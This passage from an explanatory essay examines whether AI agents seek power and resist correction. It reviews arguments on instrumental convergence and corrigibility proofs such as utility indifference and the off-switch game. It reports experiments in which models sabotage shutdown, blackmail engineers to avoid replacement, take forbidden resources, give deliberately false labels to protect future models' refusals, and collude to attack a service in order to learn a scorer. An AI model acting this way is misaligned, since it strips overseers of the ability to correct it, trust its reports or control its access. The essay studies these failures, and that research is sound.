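The exception is absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome for certain. No other position is better for any goal, so the prediction that an agent will seek power is strongest when the agent has a good chance of near-total control. The warehouse robot has no such chance, whatever goal it is given. The prediction is much weaker in a world of many rivals, where seeking power is risky and rules out other things the agent may want.

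Tarsney also considers agents that dislike power for its own sake. He argues that someone who knows nothing about an agent's goals has as much reason to expect it to like power as to dislike it. But he does not claim that real AI systems will have random goals, and the owners of an objective slot know what they put in it.

### Useful for a goal, and worth the price

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, points out that Bostrom infers too quickly that an agent will do what would help it achieve its goals. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, yet he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. The argument for catastrophe needs the even stronger claim that many agents would pursue power so far that humanity permanently loses control of its future.

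Thorstad also objects to how the argument counts states. The earlier theorem by Turner and colleagues treats being switched off as a single state that an agent can never leave, and implies that most reward functions favor avoiding it. Thorstad replaces this state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can move between but never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, the same theorem implies that most reward functions favor going in. Either this is an easy way to make agents safe, or a sensible agent would see that the states in Dreamland are all much alike, in which case the number of states is little help in predicting what the agent will do.

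In Pac-Man, too, the result can be changed just by dividing up the endings differently. If the game has ten ghosts of different colors and counts death by each as a separate ending, ten of the twelve endings are fatal, and the best ending is fatal in five-sixths of the rearrangements.

Thorstad also objects that we learn little about an actual agent by rearranging its values. A man might value helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers would make him a robber, but it doesn't follow that he could easily have become one. Adding blackmail and murder to his options creates many more rearrangements in which he harms her, without making him any more dangerous. His values came from his upbringing, as an AI's would come from its training.

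Arbital's *Instrumental convergence* defends the claim for goals that are "compactly describable", such as making paperclips or keeping a button pressed. This largely avoids the problem of the colored ghosts, since a short goal will seldom rank ten nearly identical deaths differently. Short goals also fit an objective slot better, because people write short objectives. But there is no agreed list of short goals to count, so the claim depends on whether the examples are typical. Tarsney adds that the exact share of goals that lead to power-seeking hardly matters for the first superintelligent agent, since even a 50% chance that it would seek power is more than enough to worry about.

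Thorstad doubts that advanced agents will have values bad enough to lead to catastrophe. He told GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to imagine it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. When he asked whether it would give every living person tumors to speed up research, it refused on moral grounds. But a model's description of what it would do is weak evidence of how it would act as an agent. Turner's dissertation also counters this kind of reassurance by arguing that an AI may know what people want and still search for something else.

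Thorstad grants that goals could go badly wrong if people had to formalize them and build them into the agent. An objective slot that holds a formula is close to this case. The planner's world model may predict that a plan will horrify people, but that prediction won't affect which plan it chooses unless the formula penalizes that reaction.

He thinks one kind of misalignment that would be bad enough is "rapid swamping", in which an agent values a goal so highly that achievable amounts of it outweigh the harm of disempowering people. The warehouse formula has the same structure on a tiny scale, since six extra parcels outweigh a collision that is certain to happen.

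### An agent with one goal

Francis Heylighen argues in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) that instrumental convergence rests on a mistaken idea of intelligence, because it assumes that a single overriding goal determines everything an agent does. Evolution instead gave animals and people many separate checks, such as fear, hunger and a dislike of bitter tastes, which respond to different circumstances and often conflict. When one check strongly favors a plan and another strongly opposes it, the conflict usually keeps the plan from going too far.

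He believes language models absorb a similar mixture from human writing. If someone asks a model to design a system that maximizes paperclip production, it will look for steps that seem plausible and useful, and he puts the probability that it will propose using human flesh at zero. That is a very confident claim, and it concerns what a model suggests when asked for a plan, not what it does over a long task.

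Heylighen also argues that a single-minded maximizer would be incompetent. To remove every obstacle to making paperclips, it would have to consider hurricanes, rust, termites, nesting birds and software bugs, as well as every person alive. Each solution would create new problems. For example, replacing wood with metal keeps out termites, but metal can rust. The number of combinations would soon exceed what any physically possible computer could examine.

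This shows an agent can't find the best possible plan, but it doesn't need to. V-JEPA 2 finds good movements by trying 800 at a time, without examining every movement its arm could make. An agent can likewise remove one obstacle, such as a person who is about to interrupt it, without a list of all the others.

Heylighen's point about competing values is more persuasive, but it is not reassuring about objective slots. A planner with a slot has the single score that he thinks a sensible agent lacks, and he warns that forcing one on a language model would encourage it to exploit loopholes. Designers can write several concerns into the slot, but adding them together still produces a single score. Hard constraints are closer to the checks he describes, but the warehouse owners have to think of each one themselves, whereas people fear heights without anyone having to specify it.

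### Goals that people choose

The warehouse owners choose objectives by writing down jobs they want done, not by rearranging numbers at random, so the count of rearrangements is mostly irrelevant. But the reason for the refueling comparison still applies, since nearly every job people would give a robot requires it to be running, charged and able to move around. Survival and resources may therefore be useful for a larger share of chosen goals than of random ones.

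Whether those means are worth pursuing depends on what the agent gives up to get them and how long it can benefit from them. Suppose the robot delivers 30 parcels an hour. If it spent 20 minutes taking charged batteries from the other robots, it would need fewer breaks and could then deliver 34 an hour.

| Length of job | Parcels without the batteries | Parcels with the batteries |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 30 | 23 |
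| 3 hours | 90 | 91 |
| 8 hours | 240 | 261 |

The formula is the same in every row and has no term for batteries. The robot has a reason to take them only if the job lasts longer than about 2.8 hours. Giving it eight separate one-hour jobs, each scored only on its own hour, would remove this incentive, but it would also discourage useful investments, such as clearing a cluttered aisle in the morning to save time all day. The time limit also has to apply to everything in the score. If a critic trained on full shifts estimates the value of the robot's position at the end of each hour, its estimates can restore the incentive to take the batteries.

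Limiting a goal's subject matter helps less reliably. Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent whose only goal is to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible. Hoarding resources or developing new technology would be irrational for this agent, because it would delay the milk. But Thorstad quotes an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell in which an AI that has to cure cancer as quickly as possible gives every living person tumors so that it can test millions of compounds at once.

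Both goals are narrow and must be achieved quickly. The milk goal is harmless because the ordinary way to get milk is also the fastest. An agent told to make it as certain as possible that there will be milk on Friday, with several days to spare, would have a reason to buy extra cartons, then a second refrigerator, then a generator in case the power fails. Turner's dissertation describes a similar case from Marvin Minsky, an early AI researcher, in which a machine turns the whole Earth into computing equipment to improve its chances of proving one mathematical conjecture.

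The agent also has to be able to find the drastic plan, which a robot whose world model covers only shelves and parcels can't do. If its owners install a better world model that includes the other robots, the same objective could start to favor taking those robots' batteries. An objective that was safe with the old planner and world model therefore needs testing again after every upgrade to either.

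## How do language-model agents behave when given a stated goal?

A goal in a language model's prompt is as easy to read and replace as one in an objective slot, but no planner is bound to maximize it. Experiments on language-model agents can therefore show how a trained policy responds to a goal, but not what a planner would do with the same goal.

An agent given a stated goal may not fully use its abilities to pursue it. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) measures how fully models use their abilities on tasks that require them to combine several. Most of the models it tested, from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI, did worse than their separate abilities allowed. The agent in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) handled tasks with intermediate goals well, but cues that only looked like goals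 could sway it.

Agents can also drift from a goal over a long task. *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike et al., 2025) tested two kinds of prompt, one that only described the goal and one that added sentences such as "your one and only goal is to maximize profits". Every agent drifted when other messages pushed it toward a competing goal, but the stronger wording reduced the drift considerably.

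*Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) found that most leading models could by then resist this kind of pressure and keep to the goal of maximizing a hedge fund's profits in a stock-trading simulation. But when they took over from a weaker agent that had already drifted, and could see its past actions, they often drifted too. A planner's objective formula isn't changed by its record of past decisions, whereas a goal in a prompt is one piece of text among many, and the rest of the text can shift the model's behavior away from that goal.

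### A task and a shutdown order

In 2025, Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI behavior, gave models a series of math problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. OpenAI's o3 frequently sabotaged the shutdown, sometimes even after being told to comply.

In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025) rebuilt the test at Google DeepMind to find out whether models were protecting themselves or trying to finish the job. They ran Gemini 2.5 Pro 1,000 times with each version of the instructions and counted a run as compliant only if the model's next step would shut it down.

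| Instructions to the model | Immediate compliance |
|---|---|
| Solve the problems, with no advance word about shutdown | 7% |
| Solve the problems, but allow a shutdown if one comes | 84% |
| Allowing shutdown takes priority over everything else | 100% |
| The same, and a newer model will replace this one | 100% |
| Original instructions, with the shutdown order after the task | 100% |

The 7% looks worse than it is, because this strict count also failed a model that tried to hand in its answers early or save its work. The last two rows are the most informative, because a model with a strong drive to survive should resist most when it faces replacement, and should resist whether or not it has finished its math. Gemini did neither. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied every time in these two versions, over 500 runs each.

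Palisade's follow-up found that clearer instructions reduced resistance to shutdown but didn't eliminate it. Rajamanoharan and Nanda found that Palisade's wording worked less well than their own in their version of the test, but they don't claim that theirs would work elsewhere. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), a critique of the wider evidence, adds that most of Palisade's results with twelve other models could count as evidence against widespread resistance.

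One reader of the DeepMind post thought the original warning was clear enough, since a person told to take a quiz, and to let go of their pen if anyone comes to take it, wouldn't hide the pen. One of the researchers replied that an escape room is a better comparison. The problems were trivially easy and the shutdown notice was unexpected, so the model's reasoning often raised the possibility that getting past the notice was the real puzzle. An automated classifier found this in 33% of the noncompliant runs without a warning, and in 89% of the much smaller number of noncompliant runs with one.

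Another reader argued that the results fit instrumental convergence. Shutdown would have stopped the model from finishing its task, so the model had a reason to prevent it, and an explicit order outweighed that reason. On this view, developers can forbid bad methods one at a time, but they can't list them all in a prompt. The researcher agreed that a task can create such reasons. He was much less worried about them if developers can get the model to obey a general constraint written in plain English, such as never doing anything that the model's fully informed creators would reject.

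The experiment supports the first half of each position. The unfinished task seems to have caused the resistance, and one clear instruction ended it. But that instruction was specifically about shutdown. The researcher doubted that a generic order to obey the user's intent would have worked, because the model couldn't tell what the user intended in such a strange situation.

### Forbidden shortcuts

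In December 2024, Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, ran influential experiments that compared strong goal instructions with weaker ones or none. The experiments showed that models could undermine oversight in pursuit of a goal. In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) classify these experiments as demonstrations of what models can do when strongly nudged, whereas they wanted to know what models tend to do in more ordinary work.

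The study used seven office-like computer tasks, each with an official procedure and a shortcut. In one, a cloud service is about to slow down because its budget is 500 credits short. The agent can cut usage and ask for an extension, or it can take credits from another team without the finance department's approval. A program checks the files and accounts afterward to see what the agent did, so the results don't depend on interpreting its reasoning. Ten models did all eight versions of each task three times, for 210 runs per version.

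| Version of the task | Runs with the shortcut |
|---|---|
| Shortcut forbidden, official route open | 4 |
| The same, with monitoring | 6 |
| Vague rules about the shortcut | 14 |
| Shortcut forbidden, success critical | 4 |
| Shortcut forbidden, success critical, existential stakes | 3 |
| Shortcut allowed | 17 |
| Shortcut allowed but useless | 1 |
| Shortcut forbidden, official route blocked | 37 |

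Agents took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs (5.1%), and the rules allowed it in 18 of those 86. Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of the 86, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took it in 168 runs each.

The agents' behavior depended on whether the shortcut was useful, as the difference between 17 and 1 shows, which is some evidence for instrumental reasoning. But even when breaking a rule was the only way to succeed, they broke one in fewer than a fifth of runs. GPT-5.5 reported that the credits were still short and stopped, whereas GLM-5.1 took the other team's credits and noted that finance would sort it out later.

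Telling these language models that success was critical made no measurable difference to how often they broke the rules. A planner whose score includes a fixed penalty for breaking a rule would break it whenever the reward was large enough. The language models don't seem to trade off a stated goal against a stated rule in this way, at least in short tasks like these.

Only 11 transcripts contained a clear sign that the model suspected it was being tested, and in ten of those it didn't take the shortcut. A model could suspect a test without writing that it did. The tasks were brief simulations with no real people to harm, so the 5.1% isn't an estimate of how often agents misbehave in real work.

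A test with more suggestive prompts gave much higher rates. *SchemeArena* (Ruan, Nair and colleagues, 2026) found that adding an explicit long-term goal raised the share of runs with apparent scheming from between a fifth and a third to about three-quarters or more, while pressure alone added little. The models were older, the researchers had kept only scenarios in which at least one model schemed, and their automated judge flagged too many runs. The agents were also given long-term goals such as securing their own continued deployment. Agents that pursued these goals were partly following their prompts, so the result is weak evidence about how agents behave when given harmless goals.

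### The same prompt after different training

In Anthropic's 2025 study of agentic misalignment, models acted as agents in fictional companies, and some blackmailed an engineer to avoid shutdown. The study tested a goal conflict and a threat of replacement, separately and together, to find out which led to harmful behavior. Later work at Anthropic suggests that the models' training was also a cause.

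In one evaluation, Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in up to 96% of runs. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reports that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has done so in the same evaluation. The change came from new training rather than better goals in the prompt.

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, think the older models' safety training had a gap because it consisted almost entirely of chat, with hardly any cases in which the model used tools and acted on its own. In their view, when the model faced a situation this training didn't cover, it fell back on what it had learned from ordinary text. It treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and behaved as an AI in such a story might. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude.

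To test the explanation, the researchers trained a model on invented stories about well-behaved AIs and on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow. The stories weren't about blackmail, yet the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%.

The newer models' perfect scores are weaker evidence than they look, because some of those models were trained on scenarios very similar to the test. Kutasov and colleagues first trained a model on examples of good behavior in about 10,000 such scenarios, which reduced misbehavior only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also included the model's ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%. But training on near-copies of a test can improve the score without improving behavior much elsewhere. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had such training, almost never resorted to blackmail but still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude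 Opus 4.5, which had no such training.

Training on a small set of conversations in which the model advises a person facing an ethical dilemma matched the gain from 28 times as much near-copy training data. The resulting model also did better on a broader set of tests, which makes it more likely that it had learned something general.

The warehouse owners can therefore learn less about an agent's behavior from the goal in its prompt than it seems. An agent might handle "deliver as many parcels as possible" sensibly this year and badly after an update, even though the goal is the same. A planner's behavior can also change when someone replaces its world model, but it still scores plans by the same formula.

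### Aims that aren't in the prompt

Lynch, Hughes and colleagues built new scenarios for current models in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (2026). In one, the founder of a failing startup asks an agent to tidy up company records in a way that hides a payment to himself. Over 20 runs per model, DeepSeek V4 altered the records every time, GPT-5.5 did so 13 times, and Claude Opus 4.8 did so once. In another run, GPT-5.5 warned the founder's lawyer and investors after he had told it to stop. GPT-5.5 could therefore help conceal a fraud or expose one when given the same kind of request, though its developer's rules call for a plain refusal in both cases.

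These rates don't rank the models fairly, because the researchers searched for situations that produced failures and adjusted those situations against particular models. The models may also have recognized that they were being tested. In a different scenario, Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with its employer's research in 19 of 20 runs, covertly in 11, and mentioned in 12 of the 20 that it might be in an evaluation.

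The same researchers ran a more controlled experiment, in which a model judged whether another AI had followed an operator's order. In every record the model read, the AI had refused on ethical grounds, for example when ordered to help with mass surveillance, so the right label was always "non-compliant". The researchers kept the records and the question fixed and changed only what the prompt said would happen to the labels.

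In the first version, developers would train future models against behavior labeled "non-compliant". Claude Mythos Preview, as the judge, gave the false label "compliant" in 86% of 90 attempts. In the second version, developers would train models against behavior labeled "compliant", and the judge's error rate fell to 17%. With no stated consequence, its error rate was 28%. For Opus 4.8, the rate fell from 74% in the first version to 3% in the second. In its written reasoning, the judge often acknowledged the refusal and then said that an honest label would teach future models to obey harmful orders.

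Models from other companies made such errors far less often in the first version, between 1% and 14% of the time. But the researchers chose refusals that Claude models tend to consider important and didn't look as hard for causes that other models might defend.

The task's wording was part of the problem. When the researchers specified that a refusal counts as non-compliant whatever the reason, Mythos Preview's false labels fell to 7%. In most of the remaining cases it gave no valid label, usually because it declined to take part. When the researchers kept the looser wording but added an official option to decline, the Claude judges mostly used it, though some still returned false labels in up to 27% of attempts.

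The aim to "protect future models' willingness to refuse" came from the models' training, not from the original prompt. Many people would sympathize with that aim, but it makes the written goal a poor guide to what the agent is doing. Arguments about Goodhart effects usually assume an agent that takes its stated objective too literally, whereas these judges set theirs aside.

### Does reinforcement learning make it worse?

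Reinforcement learning rewards a model for results, so a model seems likely to pick up habits such as resisting shutdown or gathering resources during this stage of training. *Evaluating the Paperclip Maximizer* (Yufei He and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark called InstrumentalEval to test whether this happens in language models. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson, 2026) used the same benchmark to follow one model through its training.

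The model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, is useful for this because its developers released many intermediate versions. They trained it first on example answers, then on pairs of better and worse answers, and finally with reinforcement learning on problems such as math and code, where a program can check the result. Alparslan and colleagues gave 16 versions the same 76 prompts. GPT-4o scored each answer from 0 to 1 for instrumental behavior, and a score of at least 0.5 counted as a case of it.

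| Version of the model | Share of answers counted |
|---|---|
| After example answers | 25.0% |
| After better and worse pairs | 38.2% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 200 | 46.1% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 800 | 22.4% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 1,375 | 17.1% |
| Final release | 11.8% |

Two studies of this model could therefore reach opposite conclusions. Comparing the first row with step 200 suggests that further training nearly doubles instrumental behavior, while comparing it with the final release suggests that further training halves it. Comparisons between finished models from different companies are also harder to interpret, because those models differ in size, data and safety training.

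The evidence for the early rise is weaker than the evidence for the drop from the first version to the last. Most of the rise happened before reinforcement learning began, and the further increase up to step 200 amounts to six prompts out of 76, with overlapping error margins. When a second judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash, scored the same answers, it agreed with GPT-4o only 55% of the time at step 200, barely better than chance, compared with 88% at the final release. The paper gives slightly different p-values for the drop in the abstract and the main text, but all are below 0.05. The rate also fell in a 32-billion-parameter version of the model, from 35.5% to 22.4%.

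The drop may instead have occurred because Alparslan and colleagues cut off every answer at 1,024 tokens, or roughly 750 words. This kind of training often makes models write longer reasoning, so the later versions may have run out of room before they described a plan. The paper doesn't test this explanation.

The prompts are a problem for both studies. One prompt asks a model that is organizing a climate conference how it would handle skeptics who might disrupt the event, "including any steps you might take that humans may not immediately notice". A model that lists discreet steps is answering the question, but the judge's instructions define instrumental behavior as pursuing intermediate goals that nobody explicitly requested. The benchmark also scores only what a model writes, so it can't show whether the model would act the same way with real tools.

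Even if the drop is real, it may not carry over to other kinds of training. Training with a program that checks math answers does little to reward a model for acquiring resources or avoiding shutdown. Reinforcement learning on long tasks, where more time and computing power help, could have a different effect.

### Agents that studied their scorer

OpenAI's agents were taking part in an internal test of hacking skills when they attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, worked with a researcher from Redwood Research to examine what the agents had done and written. The main findings are in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

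Some of the test's exercises were accidentally impossible, and agents given one started looking for another way to get a passing score. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart worked together, and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR concludes that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, and less to steal the answers.

The agents also thought the scorer would check whether they had solved each exercise in the intended way. Much of their joint effort before the attack went into getting around that check, though METR understands that OpenAI had never built it.

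METR found that agents recognized the attack as outside their assigned tasks and joined it anyway, which doesn't fit well with LeCun's remark that the agents did exactly what people had asked. The incident looks more like the blocked version of the office tasks, where agents couldn't succeed by the official route and broke rules most often. But the agents in this incident were far more persistent, and there were hundreds of them.

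The agents evidently got part of their target from the evaluation, which had a scorer to satisfy. Training may also have contributed, since developers reward agents for passing scores, but METR didn't investigate the earlier incidents during training and can't say how much. Its staff had six days on site and more than a thousand very long transcripts to analyze, and they relied heavily on AI agents for the analysis, which they describe as often unreliable.

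## Will the agent let people change its objective?

People correct an agent with an objective slot by writing a new objective into the slot. But a planner scores every future by its current objective, including futures in which that objective has been replaced, so it may have a reason to stop people from replacing it.

Suppose the warehouse owners plan to raise the collision penalty from five points to fifty at noon. Under the old penalty, the robot makes its runs slowly and averages 1.75 points on each. After the change, it will wait until the aisle is empty, which earns only 1.0 point per run under the old formula. Over an afternoon of 100 runs, the old formula gives 175 points if the penalty stays the same and 100 if the owners raise it. If the robot can avoid the technician until evening by taking a detour that loses 10 points, it will still score 165, so it will take the detour even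 though the formula has no term that rewards preventing changes to it.

Whether a planner would let people change its objective depends on which objective it uses to score future outcomes and whether it expects the edit to change its actions.

### Tamper, ignore or defend

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, imagine an agent that can rewrite its own utility function at any step. They compare three ways for it to value an action:

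$$\begin{aligned}
\text{Hedonistic:}\quad & \mathbb{E}_{\text{same}}\Big[\sum_{k\ge t}\gamma^{k-t}\,u_{k+1}\Big]\\
\text{Ignorant:}\quad & \mathbb{E}_{\text{same}}\Big[\sum_{k\ge t}\gamma^{k-t}\,u_{t}\Big]\\
\text{Realistic:}\quad & \mathbb{E}_{\text{real}}\Big[\sum_{k\ge t}\gamma^{k-t}\,u_{t}\Big]
\end{aligned}$$

Here $u_t$ is the agent's current utility function, $u_{k+1}$ is the one it will have after step $k$, and $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later steps count for less. The average $\mathbb{E}_{\text{same}}$ assumes that the agent will keep following its current policy however it edits itself. The average $\mathbb{E}_{\text{real}}$ accounts for how an edit would change its later choices.

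The hedonistic agent evaluates the future using whatever utility function it will have then, so its best move is to replace its current function with one that gives every outcome the maximum score. In the paper's example, a chess program finds a bug that lets it enter a command setting its utility to 1 forever. After that, it only has to stop anyone from changing the function back.

The ignorant agent leaves the slot alone. In the warehouse, it would predict 175 points for the afternoon with or without the edit, so it would have no reason to give up 10 points for a detour. The same ignorance makes it careless, because it could wreck its own software without expecting any loss.

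The realistic agent protects its objective from edits because, by the calculation at the start of this section, the edit would lose it 75 points. Everitt and colleagues prove that such an agent will change itself only in ways that do equally well by its original utility function. An earlier result, in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), was based on the assumption that the agent edits itself only when it strictly gains by doing so.

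The proof is reassuring only if the original function is right. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that if the designers got it wrong and want to fix it, the agent will resist. If the designers meant the function to improve as the agent learns, the agent will want to stop learning. The model doesn't include outsiders who edit the agent, so the proof doesn't show that the agent would resist them. But the reasoning carries over easily, since a new objective changes what the agent does later in the same way whoever installs it.

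### Rocks and diamonds

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) describes a small grid on which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The designers want diamonds, but the agent's starting objective wrongly rewards rocks. If the agent walks over the user's square, the user corrects the objective. Two other squares let the agent flip the rewards for rocks and diamonds itself.

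An agent that maximizes whatever reward it will receive sets both rewards to +1 and collects everything. An agent that plans by its current objective and foresees the effect of a correction walks around the user to avoid being corrected, and gathers rocks. An agent that plans by its current objective but ignores future changes to that objective walks straight past the user, accepts the correction and gathers diamonds.

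The agent that ignores changes does well partly because the user is standing in its way, and it wouldn't seek out a correction. It may also waste effort by pushing rocks into the goal area that it later has to clear out. Because it doesn't protect its objective from people, it doesn't protect it from accidents either. Everitt and colleagues think the choice between the two designs depends on which matters more.

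Their argument also assumes that the objective affects the world only through the agent's actions. Suppose the warehouse displays the robot's collision penalty on a screen, and workers step aside when the penalty is low. A planner that predicts this has a reason to lower the penalty, even if it ignores how the change would affect its own later choices.

### What the planner can foresee

The planner in LeCun's slides is closest to the ignorant agent. It chooses a whole sequence of actions using its current cost function, as if it would carry out all of them, so it doesn't consider that someone might change that function partway through.

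Shutdown is different, because a robot without power doesn't move, whatever actions its planner has chosen. A world model trained on enough shifts could learn this. It could also learn that shutdown often comes just after a technician walks toward the robot, and the planner would then have a reason to keep the robot away from technicians.

A critic learns from records of past costs, so it could also make the planner sensitive to edits, even if the robot has no concept of an objective. If engineers rescore those records with the current formula, the critic will tend to rate situations that led to an edit as bad, because the robot went on to pursue something else. The planner will then avoid those situations, much as a realistic agent would. If the records keep the costs calculated by the formula in use at the time, the critic will rate situations that led to a lenient formula as good, and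 the planner will seek them out, much as a hedonistic agent would.

The practical question is whether the world model or the critic represents the objective slot, the people who edit it, or what tends to happen after an edit. V-JEPA 2, which looks one arm movement ahead, almost certainly represents none of these. Engineers could probably keep this information out of a warehouse robot too, but they could hardly keep it out of an assistant that reads its owners' email, since an email may mention that the assistant gets new instructions on Monday.

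### Compensating the agent for shutdown

If the agent can foresee a correction, its designers might try to ensure that it loses nothing by being corrected. In *Utility indifference*, Armstrong (2010) imagines an AI whose guard has a finger on a detonator. An AI that cares about the explosion has a reason to take control of the detonator or the guard, so Armstrong asks what would follow if the AI were indifferent to the explosion.

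Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, develop the idea for an agent with a shutdown button, which they treat as a simple stand-in for corrections in general. The agent has a normal utility function $U_N$ and another, $U_S$, that rewards shutting down. If shutting down scores too little, the agent has a reason to stop people pressing the button. If it scores too much, the agent has a reason to get the button pressed, perhaps by behaving badly on purpose. To balance the two, Soares and colleagues add a correction that depends on the agent's first action $a_1$:

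$$U=\begin{cases}U_N & \text{if nobody presses the button}\\ U_S+f(a_1) & \text{if someone does,}\end{cases}$$

$$f(a_1)=\mathbb{E}[U_N\mid\text{not pressed};a_1]-\mathbb{E}[U_S\mid\text{pressed};a_1].$$

Suppose the robot expects 240 points from a normal shift and 10 from a clean shutdown. The correction then adds 230 points for a shutdown, so the robot expects 240 whether or not someone presses the button. Soares and colleagues prove that such an agent won't give up any points to make a press more or less likely, and that it will still shut down when someone presses the button.

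Unfortunately, the robot won't give up any points to keep the button working either. If it is writing software for a new forklift, and making the forklift obey the button would lower its score by one point, it will leave that feature out.

| Forklift | Normal shift | $U_S$ if pressed | Correction | Total if pressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obeys the button | 239 | 10 | 229 | 239 |
| Ignores the button | 240 | −1,000 | 1,240 | 240 |

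However terrible an unstoppable forklift is according to $U_S$, the correction makes up for it, so the robot saves itself the point.

The agent can also raise its expected score by controlling when the button gets pressed. For example, a coin toss might give it 10 points for heads and none for tails. If it only watches, it expects 5 points. If it builds a small arm that presses the button on tails, the button stays unpressed only on heads, so its expected score without a press rises to 10. The correction gives it the same 10 points after a press, so it builds the arm. In a larger setting, it could take wild gambles and have itself shut down whenever they failed.

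Soares and colleagues think a different way of reasoning about hypothetical cases might fix the coin problem. They are less hopeful about the forklift problem, because compensation is central to the method. They also reject the simpler remedy of penalizing the agent for deceiving the programmers or blocking the button. The agent would still have a reason to search for tricks that the penalty doesn't cover, and they think an agent shouldn't run a search that would harm people if it succeeded.

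### Deferring to someone who knows better

Another approach gives the agent a positive reason to accept correction. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) study a robot that is trying to do what a person wants but isn't sure what that is. The robot can carry out its plan, switch itself off, or propose the plan and wait for the person to let it go ahead or switch it off.

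Suppose the robot thinks the plan is worth +1 to the person with probability 0.6 and −1 with probability 0.4. Acting immediately is worth $0.6-0.4=0.2$ on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the person knows the plan's value and decides rationally, they will allow it when it is good and stop it when it is bad, so deferring to them is worth $0.6\times 1+0.4\times 0=0.6$. The robot gains 0.4 over acting immediately by leaving its off switch alone, because it learns from the person's decision whether the plan is good.

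That gain shrinks as the robot becomes more confident, and it shrinks further if the person sometimes makes the wrong decision.

| Chance the plan is good | Act now | Defer, person never errs | Defer, person errs 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.95 |

In the last two rows, a robot with a fallible owner does better by bypassing the off switch. With these payoffs, a robot that thinks its plan is probably good gains by deferring only if the person's error rate is lower than the robot's own chance of being wrong. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model human error differently, assuming that people make mistakes mostly when little is at stake, but they find the same tension between the robot's uncertainty and the person's reliability. Sometimes the robot shouldn't defer, as when a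 self-driving car is taking a toddler to preschool and the child could switch it off.

*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) similarly finds that when the owner has limited rationality, a robot that is certain of what the owner wants will disable the switch. Making the robot as uncertain as possible wouldn't work, though, because a robot with no idea what its owner wants can't choose useful plans to propose. In the game, the owner is also the robot's only source of information. If there were another, the robot might disable the switch, look up the answer, and decide for itself.

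This design would replace the parcel formula in the objective slot with a set of possible formulas and a probability for each. The agent would then treat people's corrections as evidence about which formula is right. In the rocks-and-diamonds grid, an agent like this goes to the user as soon as it can to learn the right objective. Everitt and colleagues warn that the incentive to learn could be too strong and lead the agent to interrogate the user by force.

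### When the error is in the uncertainty itself

Carey (2017) objects in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* that the robot accepts correction only if its designers have described its uncertainty correctly. (CIRL, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the general framework behind the off-switch game.) In his example, a robot can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50, and only the person knows which. But in one robot out of ten, a programmer has typed a plus sign instead of a minus, so the robot believes the risky action is worth 2 or 54.

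The faulty robot is still uncertain, but the risky action is better in every case it considers, so it takes that action whatever anyone tells it. An off switch doesn't help if the robot is free to ignore it. In 5% of games the robot is faulty and the true value is −50, which lowers the average score by 2.5 points. Since no game can bring in more than 2 points, the person loses overall.

If engineers force the robot to obey a shutdown order, the person can ask for the safe action and switch off any robot that disobeys, which gives an average of 0.9. The loss returns if the robot can find a way to act that gives nobody the chance to press the button. Carey therefore wants a small, verified shutdown module that works even when much of the rest of the system is wrong, and an agent with no reason to remove it.

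Defenders of this kind of agent say some disobedience is useful because people give mistaken orders. Smitha Milli and colleagues, whose model Carey adapts, proved that a robot with correct beliefs about what the person might want does no worse on average by departing from orders. They also proposed a test for robots whose beliefs might be wrong. The robot obeys for a trial period, and if its model predicted the orders badly, it keeps obeying permanently. Carey gives a counterexample in which the robot's world model doesn't distinguish a good action from a bad one. The robot predicts every order perfectly, passes the trial, and then takes the bad action forever.

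The defenders are right about mistaken orders, but people most need an off switch when the designers have made a mistake they don't know about, because then nobody can count on the robot's beliefs being correct.

### No preference about when to stop

*Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) proposes agents with no preference about how long they run. POST stands for "preferences only between same-length trajectories", where a trajectory is everything that happens until shutdown. Such a warehouse robot prefers delivering 30 parcels before a noon shutdown to delivering 20. But it has no preference between delivering 20 parcels with a noon shutdown and 60 with an evening one. Adding a parcel to either option wouldn't create a preference, as it would if the robot rated the two equally.

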